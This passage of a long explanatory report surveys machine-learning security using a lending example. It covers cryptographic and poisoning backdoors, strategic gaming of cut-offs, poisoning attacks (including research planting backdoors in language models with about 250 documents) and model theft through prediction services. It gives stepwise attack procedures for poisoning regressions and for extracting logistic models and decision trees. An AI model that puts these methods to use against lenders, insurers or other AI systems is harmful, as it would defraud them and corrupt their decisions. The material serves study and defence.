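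The trainer in this construction uses honest data and follows the prescribed algorithm, tampering only with the random numbers. A lender that checked every step of the computation would still miss the backdoor unless it also supplied the random numbers or had proof of where they came from. Attackers have tampered with random numbers before. In IEEE Spectrum's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*, Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, mentions Dual_EC_DRBG, a widely used random-number generator that turned out to have a backdoor. That generator was part of cryptographic software, so it is not evidence that anyone has planted a backdoor in a prediction model this way.

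### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. One method, already in the 2022 paper, is to add random noise to the input several times and average the model's answers. If the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, an application and its cleaned version get nearly the same average. The averaged model stays accurate if similar applicants carry similar risks. But a trainer who knows how much noise the lender adds can design a backdoor that needs a larger change, and adding more noise eventually makes honest applicants' scores inaccurate.

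*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a further problem with noise, which is that a malicious trainer can corrupt the model's answers for every application near a chosen one, so that averaging over the neighbours still gives the wrong answer. The paper's own defence queries the model far from the suspect input and grew out of an older method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers, wrapping round at some maximum, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, a user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the results. The chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%, so the most common result over many choices of u is almost certainly right.

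The same approach works on a prediction model if the true answers have enough structure. If default risk were a linear function of the seven facts, Dana's risk could be calculated from the risks of other applications. The defender can choose those at random so that each looks like an ordinary applicant's. The trainer cannot have corrupted the model's answers on many ordinary applications, because the model would then have failed its accuracy test. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that this works, one application at a time, when the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function. For a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees, their method can produce an entire clean model. In every case, the defender needs only query access to the model.

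These guarantees depend on how default risk varies with borrowers' debt and income, which the lender may not know. If the risk jumps at certain combinations of the two, the linear version has no guarantee, and the paper proves that no such defence can work for every possible population. Even when the guarantee holds, the defence returns roughly what a clean model would have returned, which may itself be wrong for Dana. A lender that knew its risks were nearly linear would have little use for the defence, since it could fit a linear model to its own hundred thousand rows on a laptop. The method is more promising where training is expensive, but there the structure of the true answers is usually harder to establish.

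Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) reach a similarly mixed result from different assumptions in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. In their game, the attacker chooses the true function, but the input that the model must classify is random. They find that a defender with unlimited computing time can often win where an efficient one cannot. Small decision trees are an exception, since defending one takes less computation than learning it from scratch. This result does not directly apply to a tree-based lending model, because it assumes that all inputs are equally likely, and loan applicants cluster around common incomes and ages.

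### Whether an insider needs cryptography

The backdoor that the data scientist plants for a friend through the £31,313 training rows has no cryptographic protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), a preprint, argues that such protection is impossible when information about the trigger reaches the model only through the labels of the training data. If a training procedure can teach the model to recognise the trigger from labelled examples, a defender who holds as many examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure to learn the trigger. A trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn would therefore also be too hard for the model to learn.

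Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret key was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. The known cryptographic backdoors avoid this limit because the attacker tampers with the training randomness or writes directly into the weights.

Kaneko's defender starts with labelled examples of the trigger, an assumption that fails at the lender. If the friend applies once, the lender has a single example and no reason to suspect it. The data scientist is already safe because nobody is looking for the trigger, so a signature scheme would only add effort and a suspicious block of code. Other insiders have even less use for such a scheme, since Hall's hidden rule in the scoring code takes a couple of lines and a loan officer can override a refusal.

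An outside supplier that hands a finished model to a suspicious client and wants to sell approvals for years would find cryptography worth the effort. A signature stops customers from reselling the approvals they bought. Technical difficulty may not deter such a supplier. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the Fourier backdoor with two free numerical packages for Python, which shows that an ordinary programmer could assemble the parts. Their statistical tests of the parameters and the model's behaviour found no evidence of a difference from clean models. Passing a handful of tests is a much weaker result than the theorem, which covers all efficient tests, and they did not try to reproduce the argument from lattice problems.

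### Applicants who respond to the cut-off

The theory of gaming users starts from a published rule and people who want to pass it. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) credit earlier researchers on spam and intrusion detection, including Dalvi and colleagues (2004), with treating such contests as games. Hardt and colleagues describe those early games as zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. That fits spam but not lending, where the lender and a reliable borrower both gain from an approval.

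In Hardt and colleagues' game, the lender moves first by publishing a classifier f. An applicant with true facts x then submits the x′ that maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the benefit of the decision and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing x into x′. The lender's payoff is the share of applicants it classifies correctly, judged by the facts they started with. It therefore chooses f while anticipating how everyone will respond.

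Suppose the lender switches to a credit score on which higher is safer, and that applicants who truly score 600 or more are good risks. A loan is worth £500 to an applicant, and each extra point costs £10 to obtain. With the cut-off at 600, an applicant at 560 can pay £400 for 40 points, get the loan and come out £100 ahead. Anyone who truly scores between 550 and 600 can profit by doing the same, so the lender approves these bad risks. It responds by raising the cut-off to 650.

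| Starting score | Cut-off at 600 | Cut-off at 650 |
|---|---|---|
| 540 | Would need to pay £600; stays put, refused | Stays put, refused |
| 560 | Pays £400, approved, gains £100 | Would need to pay £900; stays put, refused |
| 600 | Pays nothing, approved, gains £500 | Pays £500, approved, breaks even |
| 620 | Pays nothing, approved, gains £500 | Pays £300, approved, gains £200 |
| 660 | Pays nothing, approved, gains £500 | Pays nothing, approved, gains £500 |

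With the higher cut-off, the lender approves exactly the people it wanted, because only applicants who began at 600 or more find it worth paying to reach 650. (An applicant who began at exactly 600 is indifferent. Hardt and colleagues assume that such applicants don't pay, in which case a cut-off of 649 gives the same result.) But good borrowers who began between 600 and 650 must now pay for points that give the lender no new information about them.

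The example is easy to solve because its costs are *separable*. Hardt and colleagues define this as c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}, so the cost depends on the difference between one number for the destination and another for the starting point. Changes that leave the destination's number the same cost nothing, so a complicated rule has no advantage over a single cut-off on the cost scale. The lender only has to find the best cut-off, which it can do efficiently from labelled examples even when the underlying distinction between good and bad borrowers is too complicated to learn efficiently. For general costs, finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, even if the lender knows everyone's correct label. This means no efficient method exists unless P ≠ NP, a central conjecture of computer science, is false.

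### Who pays for a higher cut-off

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures the cost to qualified applicants, which the lender's payoff omits. It defines the *social burden* of a classifier as the average cost to a truly qualified person of passing it. In the example, a hundred good borrowers with scores spread evenly between 600 and 650 would spend nothing to pass the old cut-off and about £250 each, or £25,000 in total, to pass the new one.

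Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds for any cost of gaming that rises with the improvement in a person's apparent likelihood of a good outcome. If a lender starts from the cut-off that would be best without gaming, any change that makes it more accurate against gaming also raises the social burden. Accuracy peaks at some higher cut-off (650 in the example), and going beyond that hurts both the lender and the applicants. Earlier work concentrated on the two ends of this range, either ignoring gaming or suppressing it as far as possible. Milli and colleagues argue that a lender should often choose a cut-off between these two.

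The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose some applicants pay £20 per point because they have less time, less spare cash or worse advice. A £500 loan then justifies buying at most 25 points, so good borrowers in this group who start between 600 and 624 give up, and the lender refuses them. Milli and colleagues prove that the costs can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups and that the gap widens as the lender becomes more accurate. They illustrate the trade-off with credit data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, and note that creditworthy Americans already open extra credit lines just to raise their scores.

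### Gaming and real improvement

All of this assumes that the extra points are worthless to the lender. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' house, because that number predicts success. Parents who hear about the rule can fill an attic with unread books, which raises the prediction without helping the child succeed. If the family read the books, the child might benefit.

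The same field on a loan form can allow both gaming and real improvement. Dana can raise her score by moving her credit-card balance to an account that the lender cannot see, which leaves her risk unchanged, or by paying the balance off, which makes her a safer borrower. In the example, the applicant at 560 who spends £400 paying off debt might raise their true score to 600. With a cut-off of 650, the lender would then turn away a good customer and discourage others from improving.

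Hardt and colleagues judge the lender's decision by the applicant's original facts, so their model assumes that changing those facts doesn't change whether the applicant repays. Milli and colleagues make the same assumption, though they justify their cost function partly by the effort it takes to achieve better outcomes. A lender that wants to use the results therefore has to know which of its seven facts cause repayment and which are only correlated with it. Accuracy on past loans doesn't settle this, because a fact can predict repayment without causing it, just as unread books predict a child's success until parents start buying them.

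### Known costs and rational applicants

Both papers assume that the lender knows what it costs an applicant to change each fact. Ignoring gaming altogether can greatly reduce accuracy. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reports an experiment on the spam data that Hardt and colleagues had used, in which a model that ignored users' behaviour was 81% accurate before they could adapt and about 54% accurate afterwards, where guessing would give 50%. A method that anticipated the users with the correct cost function was about 80% accurate over most of the range tested. In Hardt and colleagues' own experiments, their method beat a standard classifier even when the cost estimates were significantly wrong and there was only a little gaming. But the researchers wrote the cost functions in these experiments, and a lender has no similar way to know what it costs an applicant to lie convincingly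 about home improvements.

Applicants also differ in how much they want the loan. It might be worth £1,000 to someone facing eviction, who could then rationally spend £900 to raise their score from 560 to 650. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) extends the learning result for separable costs to people who value the decision differently, so the lender can still find a nearly optimal cut-off from data. Even the best cut-off may separate good risks from bad ones poorly, because a desperate bad risk and a moderately keen good risk can end up with the same score.

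The rational applicant knows the classifier and calculates the best response to it. Milli and colleagues concede that people are unlikely to respond so exactly. Dana sees only a refusal, with no score and no price per point. Hardt and colleagues doubt that a classifier can stay secret, since rules leak and outsiders can learn them from decisions, but partial knowledge changes who is harmed. A good borrower at 620 who hasn't heard that the cutoff moved to 650 spends nothing on raising the score and is refused, while a broker who sees hundreds of decisions can coach a riskier applicant past the cutoff.

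Both papers also simplify the lender's payoff by counting every mistake equally, but an approved defaulter costs this lender 11.5 times as much as a refused good borrower. At that ratio, a few successful gamers can justify a cut-off that burdens many honest applicants, so the lender's incentives may lead it to set a stricter cut-off than accuracy alone would suggest.

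## Laboratory experiments with altered data, models and inputs

In a laboratory experiment, researchers give themselves an attacker's access to a model and measure the damage they can do with it. A successful attack shows that this access is enough to cause the damage, at least for the models and data sets they tried. It is not evidence that anyone at a real lender has that access or a reason to use it.

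### How poisoned records move a fitted model

Linear regression predicts an outcome with f(x) = w·x + b, where x holds the facts about a borrower, w gives each fact a weight and b is a constant. Training chooses the w and b that minimise the average squared gap between predictions and recorded outcomes. Because the gaps are squared, a record far from the line strongly affects where the line falls.

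Suppose a lender fits a line to predict risk from debt alone, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. It has five records with no debt and a risk of 0, and five with the maximum debt and a risk of 1, so the line predicts a risk of 0 at no debt and 1 at the maximum. An attacker then adds two records with the maximum debt and a risk of 0. The best-fitting line passes through the average risk at each end, so the predicted risk at the maximum debt falls from 1 to 5/7, or about 0.71.

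With dozens of facts per borrower, the best poison is harder to guess. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, treated the choice as one optimisation problem inside another:

maximise W(D′, θ\*) over D_p, where θ\* minimises L(D_tr ∪ D_p, θ)

D_tr is the honest training data, D_p is the poison, and θ stands for w and b. The lender unknowingly solves the inner problem by fitting its model to everything, poison included. The attacker solves the outer one by choosing poison that makes the fitted model's error W on clean records D′ as large as possible. The attack has five steps:

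1. Copy some real records at random and move their outcomes towards the opposite end of the scale.
2. Fit the model to the honest and poisoned records together.
3. Calculate how a small change to one poisoned record would shift the fitted parameters, and so the error on clean records.
4. Move that record in the direction that raises the error, and refit.
5. Repeat for every poisoned record until the error stops rising.

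Each step tends to push the poisoned records further from the original line. Earlier attacks on classifiers kept each record's label fixed and changed only its other values, but Jagielski and colleagues also changed the outcome, which usually did more damage.

They also devised a much faster attack for someone who knows only the average of each variable in the training data, how the variables vary together, and the model's answers to queries. The attack generates typical-looking records, pushes their values to the ends of the allowed range, and gives each record whichever extreme outcome is further from the model's answer. On loan data it took about a hundredth of a second, compared with 160 seconds for the optimised attack.

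### Loan rates and drug doses

The loan data came from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lending platform, and the models predicted each loan's interest rate. Jagielski and colleagues used 1,400 records per data set and poisoned between 4% and 20% of the training data. At 20%, the optimised attack gave one common type of linear model a mean squared error of 0.0376 on a scale where rates run from 0 to 1. The typical error was therefore about 0.19, nearly a fifth of the range. Poisoning affected the loan data less than data that fitted a line well, partly because the clean model's errors were already large. Across all the data sets, the attack multiplied the error by at most 155.7.

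The attacker did not need the lender's records to design the poisoned data. When the researchers designed it using substitute loan data, the resulting errors ranged from 1% smaller to 11% larger than with the real training set. They called this a black-box attack, although the attacker knew the features and the learning algorithm. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020) call the same assumptions grey-box in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*. A rival that met these assumptions by using its own loan book would still need someone to put the poisoned data into the lender's database.

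One test used data on 5,700 patients and a model that predicted doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. With 20% of the training data poisoned, the predicted dose changed by at least 139% for half the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth of them. With 8% poisoned, it changed by about 75% or more for half the patients. Siva Kumar and colleagues repeat the 8% result in Microsoft's list as an example of an attack that needs no special privileges. To poison 8% of the lender's training data, however, Dana would need to control 8,000 rows, and she has contributed only one.

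These indiscriminate attacks might suit a competitor, but a lender that tested its model on trustworthy records would probably notice them. The data scientist who wants a loan for a friend needs a narrower attack that leaves other predictions unchanged. Jagielski and colleagues say the same mathematics applies to this kind of attack, but they did not test one.

### Defences that look for the poison

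Standard methods for making regression robust did badly against the optimised attack, which multiplied one model's error on housing data by about 60. Huber regression, which reduces the influence of records far from the line, multiplied that error by a further 3.28. RANSAC, which fits the model to random subsets and looks for records that disagree, brought it down to 4.66 times the clean model's error. RONI, which discards a record if training with it makes the model noticeably worse, raised the error by 18%. It had worked against spammers who poisoned a filter with emails that each contained every word in the dictionary, but here each record did only a little harm.

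These methods look for unusual or individually damaging records, while the attack spreads the damage over many records that resemble honest ones. Jagielski and colleagues proposed a defence called TRIM, which alternates between fitting the model and discarding the records it fits worst. In the debt example, suppose TRIM starts with ten of the twelve records and happens to leave out two with no debt. The line still rises to 0.71 at the maximum debt, where the poisoned records lie 0.71 from it and the honest ones 0.29. TRIM therefore discards the two poisoned records and recovers the original line on the next fit.

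TRIM kept errors within 1% of the clean model's in nearly all the tests. It needs an estimate of how many records are poisoned. Its theoretical guarantee applies to the best possible choice of records, which the procedure may not find. The tests used the attacks that had done the most damage to undefended models, so they do not show how well TRIM would work against poisoned records designed to evade it.

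Wen and colleagues reported an attack that causes larger errors with the same share of poisoned records. They also proposed a defence, Proda, which they found more effective than TRIM. Proda fits models to many small random groups of records, so that at least one group will probably contain no poison. Wen and colleagues also argued that TRIM could take exponential time in the worst case, although it finished within a few dozen rounds in Jagielski and colleagues' experiments.

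The models in all of these tests predicted amounts, such as prices, rates and doses. TRIM may suit the lender less well, because the lender's labels are only "repaid" and "defaulted". The records that fit such a model worst include genuine borrowers who looked safe and then defaulted, and the lender needs to learn from those.

### A percentage or a count

Poisoning experiments usually report the share of the training data that the attacker controls. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, asked whether the number of poisoned items matters more. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic. They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text.

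Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Across 72 training runs, 100 poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough for every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

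The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train an existing model on a smaller set of examples. In these experiments the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed to implant it.

If an attack needs 0.1% of the training data, it takes 100 rows at a lender with 100,000 rows and 100,000 rows at a credit bureau with 100 million. Only someone who runs the bureau's database, or a very large supplier of its data, could plausibly change 100,000 rows. But if an attack needs 250 rows regardless of the size of the data set, one loan broker might supply them in a year. The bureau would then be more exposed than the lender, because more people contribute to its data.

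For some kinds of poisoning, the share of poisoned records matters at least as much as their number. In the debt example, two poisoned records among five honest ones lowered a prediction from 1 to 0.71. Among 500 honest records, they would lower it only to 0.996. Adding honest records probably doesn't weaken a backdoor in the same way, because few of them contain the trigger and counteract the poisoned ones. A large data set therefore protects the lender better against a competitor who wants to ruin every score than against a broker who wants a backdoor.

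Souly and colleagues tested only language models, so the result may not carry over to the lender's linear or tree-based model. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the initial training survives the later stages that turn a language model into a product. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

### Backdoors in tables

*BadNets*, a 2017 paper by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, made backdoors a standard topic in machine-learning security. They trained a model to recognise street signs but to classify any stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. The attacker they considered was a company that trains models for others or publishes them for download.

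In a table of loan records, the backdoor trigger has to be a combination of field values. *CatBack* (2025) lists a way to plant a backdoor without editing stored data, by changing the data-loading program so that it inserts the trigger during training. The consultant who helps the lender with training could do this, and an audit of the stored rows would find nothing wrong.

A trigger with an impossible value, such as an age of 200, is easy for a model to learn but also easy for a validation check to catch. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) tested less conspicuous triggers that combined the most common values of three fields. No single value was suspicious, but the attacker could look for a combination that rarely occurred. These attacks required poisoning up to 3% of the training rows (3,000 rows at the lender), more than triggers with out-of-range values, because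 the model had to learn not to react to each common value separately. In one of the less successful cases, poisoning 3% of the rows produced a backdoor that worked 90% of the time on average.

Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, needed far fewer. The team, from the German insurer Debeka and the University of Koblenz, attacked neural networks and boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees and are common in insurance and lending. They used two public data sets, one of about 13,900 health-insurance customers and the amounts they claimed, and the other of about 15,400 vehicle claims, 6% of them fraudulent. The imagined attacker was an insurance broker or local branch that could add false customers to the training data and would earn larger bonuses by selling cheaper policies.

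One false customer, recorded with a low claim, was a smoker with heart disease who worked as an accountant in York. The disease, city and job formed the trigger. In the health data, adding a single copy of this record to about 11,100 training records roughly halved the predicted claim for that exact customer, while the model's overall error hardly changed. This result alone shows only that the model learned one false record. A useful backdoor must also work for other people who share the trigger, so the researchers made 20 variations of the customer and measured the median prediction as they added as many as 30 records. Across all the experiments, the attacks worked well on one data set and poorly on the other.

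Kühlem and colleagues also explain how ordinary data cleaning can interfere with the attack. If the insurer deletes duplicate records, only one copy of a false customer remains. If it drops rare cities from the model's inputs, a trigger that depends on York stops working. The attacker must also decide in advance who will use the backdoor, because a customer cannot change their age or sex to match the trigger without making a false statement that could void the policy. A broker could plan for these problems by asking an employee how the insurer prepares its data.

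### Why a loan form is harder to alter than an image

An attacker can evade an image model by combining many changes that are each too small to see. Pauling and colleagues calculate the effect for a model that multiplies each input number by a weight. If there are n numbers, the average size of a weight is m, and the attacker moves every number by ε in the direction that helps, the model's score changes by εmn. A colour photograph 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers, while the lender's form has seven facts. With the same ε and m, the photograph allows a change in score about 21,500 times as large.

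A form restricts the attacker in other ways too. Some fields offer a fixed list, so Dana can call her loan "home improvement" or "debt consolidation" but nothing in between. She can't change others, such as the missed payments that the credit bureau reports. Some fields also depend on each other. If a form asks for the amount, interest rate, term and monthly instalment, someone who changes the amount must also change the instalment to match. The lender may calculate further fields privately, such as debt divided by income, so that one false answer alters several of the model's inputs.

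*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested more than 200 neural networks on five kinds of tabular data under these restrictions. The credit data, again from Lending Club, covered 1.2 million loans, and the task was to predict which borrowers would fail to repay. After preparation, the data had 47 input columns, and the attacker could not change the 19 that Lending Club controlled. Altered applications also had to satisfy ten formulas relating columns to one another and keep every value within the range seen in training. An application that broke any of these rules counted as a failed attack.

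The attack had two stages. The first followed the model's gradient, which shows how small changes to an input affect the score, and penalised changes that broke a rule. This stage requires white-box access. The second was a genetic search, which generates variations of an application, keeps the most promising and varies those again. It ran for 100 rounds with 100 new variations in each, so it could score 10,000 versions of one application. Only someone with the parameter file or a good surrogate model could realistically try that many.

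### Results on credit and phishing models

The main defence was adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers for the altered inputs. The table below shows the percentage of bad loans that each of five neural-network designs rejected before and after the attack altered the applications.

| Design | Standard training, no attack | Standard training, attacked | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked |
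|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

After standard training, four of the five designs rejected almost no bad loans once the attack had altered the applications. The restrictions on the form therefore made evasion harder but did not prevent it. The designs had performed nearly the same before the attack, so a lender comparing them only on ordinary applications would have had no reason to prefer STG.

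Adversarial training made TabTransformer and RLN much more resistant to the attack but did little for VIME. TabNet, after the same training, approved every bad loan even without an attack. TabTransformer's accuracy over all loans also fell from 63.3% to 59.0%, which the table doesn't show because it covers only bad loans. Since about a fifth of the loans were bad, this means the model rejected about 45% of good borrowers, up from about 38%. Some of its apparent resistance may come simply from rejecting more applicants.

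A model that detects phishing, in which fraudsters use fake web addresses to collect bank details, showed the same problem more clearly. With standard training, TabNet detected 93.4% of the phishing addresses before the attack and 11.0% after it. Adversarial training raised the detection rate after the attack to 91.8%. But only about 63% of the addresses the defended model flagged were phishing, compared with 95% for the undefended one, so a bank that used it would block many genuine sites.

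We can learn less from these experiments about the lender's own model. Simonetto and colleagues included XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, only to compare accuracy on ordinary data, and did not attack it. Boosted trees have no useful gradient for an attacker to follow, though a search that uses only the model's scores could still work on them. The benchmark also used a mathematical distance to limit how much an application could change, and that distance does not measure whether a loan officer would believe the altered application. A lender that checks payslips prevents changes that the benchmark may have allowed, and an applicant who forges payslips may go well past the limit.

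### Defences against an attacker who knows about them

A defence that stops an existing attack may fail against an *adaptive attack*, which is designed to defeat that defence. For example, if a lender stops revealing exact scores, an applicant's broker can train a surrogate model on past approvals and refusals and test applications on it. To test a defence fairly, researchers therefore have to tell the attacker about it and allow a second attempt.

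Simonetto and colleagues tested only defences based on adversarial training or on extra synthetic training data. Their stated reason is that, in earlier research on adaptive attacks, all defences other than adversarial training failed once attackers knew about them. That research is mostly about images, so it is weaker evidence about loan forms. Even so, a supplier's claim to have stopped a list of known attacks should not reassure the lender much.

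Adversarial training is limited because it prepares the model for attacks of roughly the size used in training. The phishing version of TabNet that caught 91.8% of altered addresses was tested on changes with a maximum distance of 0.5. With a maximum of 5, it caught none, while versions also trained on synthetic data still caught more than 40%. Whether a real fraudster could make changes that large depends on which parts of a web address they control or, at the lender, on which answers somebody checks.

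## Researchers' tests against live prediction services

In the laboratory experiments, researchers gave the attacker whatever access they wanted to study. Others have tested commercial prediction services with little more than a customer's access, trying to copy a model or find out whose data it was trained on. Their results are most relevant to threats from competitors and outside users, who rarely have access beyond the query interface.

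*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, by Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), reports the central test of copying. The researchers studied services where a business uploads a table of data, the provider trains a model on it, and customers send inputs and receive predictions. Google and BigML also let a model's owner charge other people for each prediction, so a customer who copied the model could stop paying. The researchers tested live services but targeted only models they had trained in their own accounts on public data. They reported their results to the affected providers in February 2016.

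### Solving for the weights

Most of the services returned a confidence score with each prediction, which is the probability that the model assigns to the class it predicts. For logistic regression, a very common model for yes-or-no outcomes, these scores are enough to work out the whole model. It calculates a probability p from the facts x:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

As in linear regression, w gives each fact a weight and b is a constant. Rearranging the formula gives

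ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The attacker chose x and the service returned p, so each answer gives a linear equation in which only the weights w and the constant b are unknown. With d facts there are d weights and one constant, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for all of them.

Suppose a model uses two facts and the attacker sends three queries:

| Input | p returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
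|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

The solution is b = 0.5 and w = (2, −1). The attacker can calculate any other prediction without another query. For the input (1, 1), the sum is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.818. Each query has to add new information. If the third input had been (2, 0), the answer would have confirmed w₁ and left w₂ unknown.

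If the lender's model were a logistic regression, it might have one weight for each of six facts and a separate constant for each of the 16 loan purposes. That makes 22 unknowns, so a rival that saw exact scores could recover the model from 22 well-chosen applications. The number of queries depends only on the number of unknowns, so the lender's hundred thousand training rows offer no protection. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that this could undermine a provider that trains models cheaply and recovers the cost through later fees.

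When the researchers ran this attack on their own computers, it took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Amazon's live service was harder to copy because, by default, it divided each numeric field into ranges and gave each range its own weight. The researchers found the edges of the ranges by changing one number until the score jumped, and then solved the equations as before. The whole attack cost 15 cents for a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

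| Service | Model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Images of handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records | 1,485 | 2.5 minutes |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 10.5 minutes |
| BigML | Decision tree | A survey about steak | 4,013 | 35 minutes |

Each of these copies agreed with the original on every input the researchers tested. The models were small, as are many models used in business. Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence (2022), in *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning*, reviewed published case studies and found that practitioners often choose simpler models than researchers favour.

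### Tracing a decision tree

A decision tree sorts applicants with a series of questions, such as whether their income is above £40,000. Applicants who end up at the same point, called a leaf, all get the same class and score. The score therefore doesn't change smoothly with income, and the equations above don't work. Tramèr and colleagues used the score to identify the leaf instead. If one application returns 11.42% and another returns 3.07%, they must have reached different leaves. The attack goes like this:

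1. Send a random application and note its score.
2. Move one numeric field across its range. If the score changes, keep halving the interval until it is clear where the change happens.
3. For a field with a fixed list of options, try each option and note which ones leave the score unchanged.
4. Save one application for each new leaf, and repeat the procedure on those until no new leaves appear.

At the end, the attacker knows the conditions that lead to every leaf, though the method can miss a split when leaves share a class and score. The tree trained on the steak survey had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of class and score, and the copy agreed with it on only 92% of test records.

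BigML also answered queries with blank fields, which allowed a better attack. When a query reached a question about a blank field, the tree returned the score at that point. An attacker could start with an empty form and fill in one field at a time. Only the field in the tree's first question would change the answer, so the attacker could identify it and then work down the tree layer by layer. This cut the queries needed for the credit model from 1,722 to 1,150, and the copy of the steak model now matched the original on every test record.

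Tramèr and colleagues suspected that models which combine many others, such as boosted trees, would be harder to copy accurately, but they did not test any.

### When the service returns only an answer

Even if a service hides its scores as a defence, as the lender does, an attacker who sees only "approved" or "refused" can still search for the boundary between them. Starting from one approved application and one refused application, the attacker tries the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the boundary, and repeats. Ten queries narrow the gap to about a thousandth of its original size. In 2005, Lowd and Meek published an attack on linear models that uses such searches to recover the boundary.

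In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, that attack needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving the equations. They also trained a rough copy, queried the inputs it was least certain about, and trained it again on the answers. After an average of 827 queries, the copy agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs. Copying neural networks took an average of 108,200 queries for similar agreement. The researchers ran these tests locally and left live services to later work. They did not try to copy decision trees from classes alone.

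Fifty times 22 queries is 1,100, which would take a rival with a hundred accounts at the lender eleven months. The rival would also learn less, because yes-or-no answers reveal the lender's decisions but not its risk estimates. Two models can approve the same people even if one puts a typical refused applicant's risk at 11% and the other puts it at 40%.

Rounding the scores is a compromise between showing them in full and hiding them. With four or five decimal places, the equation attack worked as well as before. With two or three, it was less accurate but still produced much better copies than an attack using classes alone. In the two-fact example, rounding to one decimal place turns the three answers into 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4. The resulting copy predicts 0.80 for the input (1, 1), while the true value is 0.82. Rounding protected decision trees better. For most of the trees tested, rounding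 to three or four decimal places severely weakened the attack, because more leaves then shared a score.

### How good a copy has to be

The strictest standard for a copy is an equal model, which gives the same answer as the original on every possible input. The copied logistic regression models came very close, with probabilities that differed from the originals' by less than a billionth.

A weaker copy still agrees with the original on most inputs, but the measured rate of agreement depends on which inputs are tested. Tramèr and colleagues tested records like those in the training data and random points from the whole range of possible inputs. Random points can include unrealistic combinations, such as a 19-year-old loan applicant with 40 years in the same job. One copy of a neural network agreed with the original on 98.2% of the ordinary records but only 94.3% of the random points.

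A model can also be as accurate as the original without always giving the same answers. If a lender's model and a rival's model each classify 90 out of 100 borrowers correctly but misclassify different people, their answers differ for 20 borrowers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) use "accuracy" for matching the original's performance on a task and "fidelity" for giving the same answers on all inputs.

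A rival that wants to make loans needs to predict accurately who will repay. If it trains only on the lender's answers, it will copy many of the lender's mistakes, though its own repayment records could correct some of them. If it wants to find good borrowers whom the lender refuses, it also has to predict the lender's refusals, so its model must agree closely with the lender's around the 8% cut-off. A customer who only wants to avoid fees needs a model that agrees with the lender's on the kinds of input they would otherwise pay for.

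A fraudster who plans to borrow and not repay, by contrast, wants an application that the lender will wrongly approve, and a more accurate model of repayment would not help find one. A copy of the lender's model has to match the lender's decisions on the altered applications the fraudster is considering, but it can be rough, because a failed attempt may lead only to a refusal. Tramèr and colleagues cite experiments by Papernot and others in which copies of neural networks agreed with their targets only about 80% of the time. The targets were still likely to misclassify inputs altered using these copies.

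### A copied email filter

Proofpoint Email Protection is a commercial filter that blocks spam and malicious messages. In 2019 it wrote its scores into email headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. Will Pearce and Nick Landers used these scores to train a copy of the filter, and presented the work at DerbyCon, a security conference. They published the code and the scored data in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019).

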